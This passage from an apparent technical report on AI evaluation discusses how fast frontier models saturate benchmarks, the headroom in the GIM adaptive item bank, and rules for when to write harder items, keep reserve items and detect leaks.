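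*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* argues that benchmark updates struggle to keep pace with frontier models because of the time and cost of writing and checking tasks. METR's experience with long tasks supports this. If the frontier's time horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would have grown about 3.5-fold between the warning in May and the update in November. Cotra had suggested in March that METR might struggle to write similar tasks hard enough to last through the year.

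### GIM, a bank that began with headroom

GIM avoided this at launch by including many problems that no model did well on. In August 2026, the best configuration had an ability of about 1.63, while the middle 90% of problem difficulties ranged from −3.3 to 10.3. That configuration got full marks on only 39% of the problems, and Patel and colleagues conclude that GIM is far from saturated.

At 0.19 units per month, the strongest model would take almost four years to reach a difficulty of 10.3. This estimate is a poor basis for planning because the growth rate comes from another scale and the highest difficulties are extrapolated from low partial scores.

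The 39% probably also understates how many problems the model has solved. GIM multiplies each mark by the judge's confidence in it, so a flawless answer can get slightly less than full marks. The 15 best people working with AI tools reached an ability of only 1.73, barely above the best model alone. This gives little evidence that the hardest problems can be solved, but it doesn't show that they are unsolvable, because people had about 15 minutes per problem.

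The August results predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so they show the headroom above older models. Patel and colleagues released the item parameters for the 615 public problems, which lets an evaluator score newer models without recalibrating the bank. The most informative result would be how many problems newer models get full marks on after every August configuration did badly on them. If there are many such problems all at once, the fitted difficulties were too high and the headroom was overestimated.

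### A replacement routine

Akhtar and colleagues recommend setting rules at the design stage for revising and retiring a benchmark. For an adaptive bank, the most important rule is when to start writing harder items, which should be surprisingly early.

With the 700-item bank from the start of this section, the standard error of a 50-item test exceeds the target of 0.35 once the strongest model's ability passes 4.35. If new items take six months to write, check and calibrate, the strongest model's ability will rise by about 1.1 units in the meantime. Work on the new items therefore has to start by the time that ability reaches 3.2, when the strongest model still fails 12% of the bank and its scores look normal.

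Models also improve in jumps. Claude Opus 4.6 came two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and had a time horizon about two and a half times as long, an increase of roughly 0.9 units of difficulty. Leaving room for one such jump lowers the starting point to 2.3, where the strongest model is still below the hardest items.

| Sign | Response |
|---|---|
| The remaining life, less one large jump, is no longer than the time needed to replace items | Start writing |
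| Fewer than 20 sound items lie near or above the strongest model's ability | Move calibrated reserve items into the bank |
| The best standard error the bank can deliver misses the target | Publish a lower bound for that model instead of a score |
| A model's ability is much higher on public items than on private ones | Look for leaks |

The 20-item threshold is a judgment call, and a bank with flatter items would need more. For the last sign, Patel and colleagues plan to review any model whose public and private ability estimates differ by more than two standard errors.

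The reserve should cover at least the growth expected during one replacement period, plus a jump. Together these come to two units in this example. About 45 matched items with discrimination 1 give a standard error of 0.3, so 50 items per unit, or 100 in all, is a reasonable minimum. Producing them at GIM's rate would take about 1,100 hours. Their difficulties should be spread across the two units, because items that are all far above the frontier can't be calibrated yet or linked to the old scale.

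The evaluator should keep the reserve items private and give them to each new model without counting them toward its score. An adaptive test gives every strong model the same few hard items, so those items are the most likely to leak. Rotating them with reserve items slows the leakage.

Items that have become too easy for the strongest models should usually stay in the bank. The adaptive software will rarely give them to a strong model, and they are still useful for testing weaker models and linking calibrations. The evaluator should remove broken items and rescore the models that took them. GIM's plan is to retire any public item that leaks and recalibrate the rest. Each of these changes, like a refit, needs a new version number.

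### When past growth misleads

The growth rate is the weakest part of the calculation. Epoch AI found that growth in the best score on its index accelerated by 90% in April 2024. An evaluator who expected two years of headroom at the old rate would have had a little over one year at the new rate.

Recent forecasts have erred in the same direction. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a frontier time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. By early March, Cotra considered this much too conservative. METR's work-week figure from November is close to that 40-hour mark, although it comes from a different set of tasks.

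Growth could also slow down. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable part of computing budgets. But more recently, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarized METR's assessment that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times). The 3.6-month doubling time from November is longer than January's 89 days, but the tasks changed in between, so comparing them doesn't show whether growth slowed.

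A change in the doubling time is hard to spot as it happens. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* argues that METR's results show a trend over several years but not over shorter periods, citing the overlapping intervals of GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were released 15 months apart. The overlap somewhat overstates the problem, because both models attempted many of the same tasks and share part of the error. But an evaluator may still need results from several new models before noticing a change.

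It is therefore safer to plan for the fastest plausible growth and to check the headroom again after every major release. If growth is slower, some reserve items will go unused for a while, but that is a much smaller problem than a test that can't measure new models for half a year.
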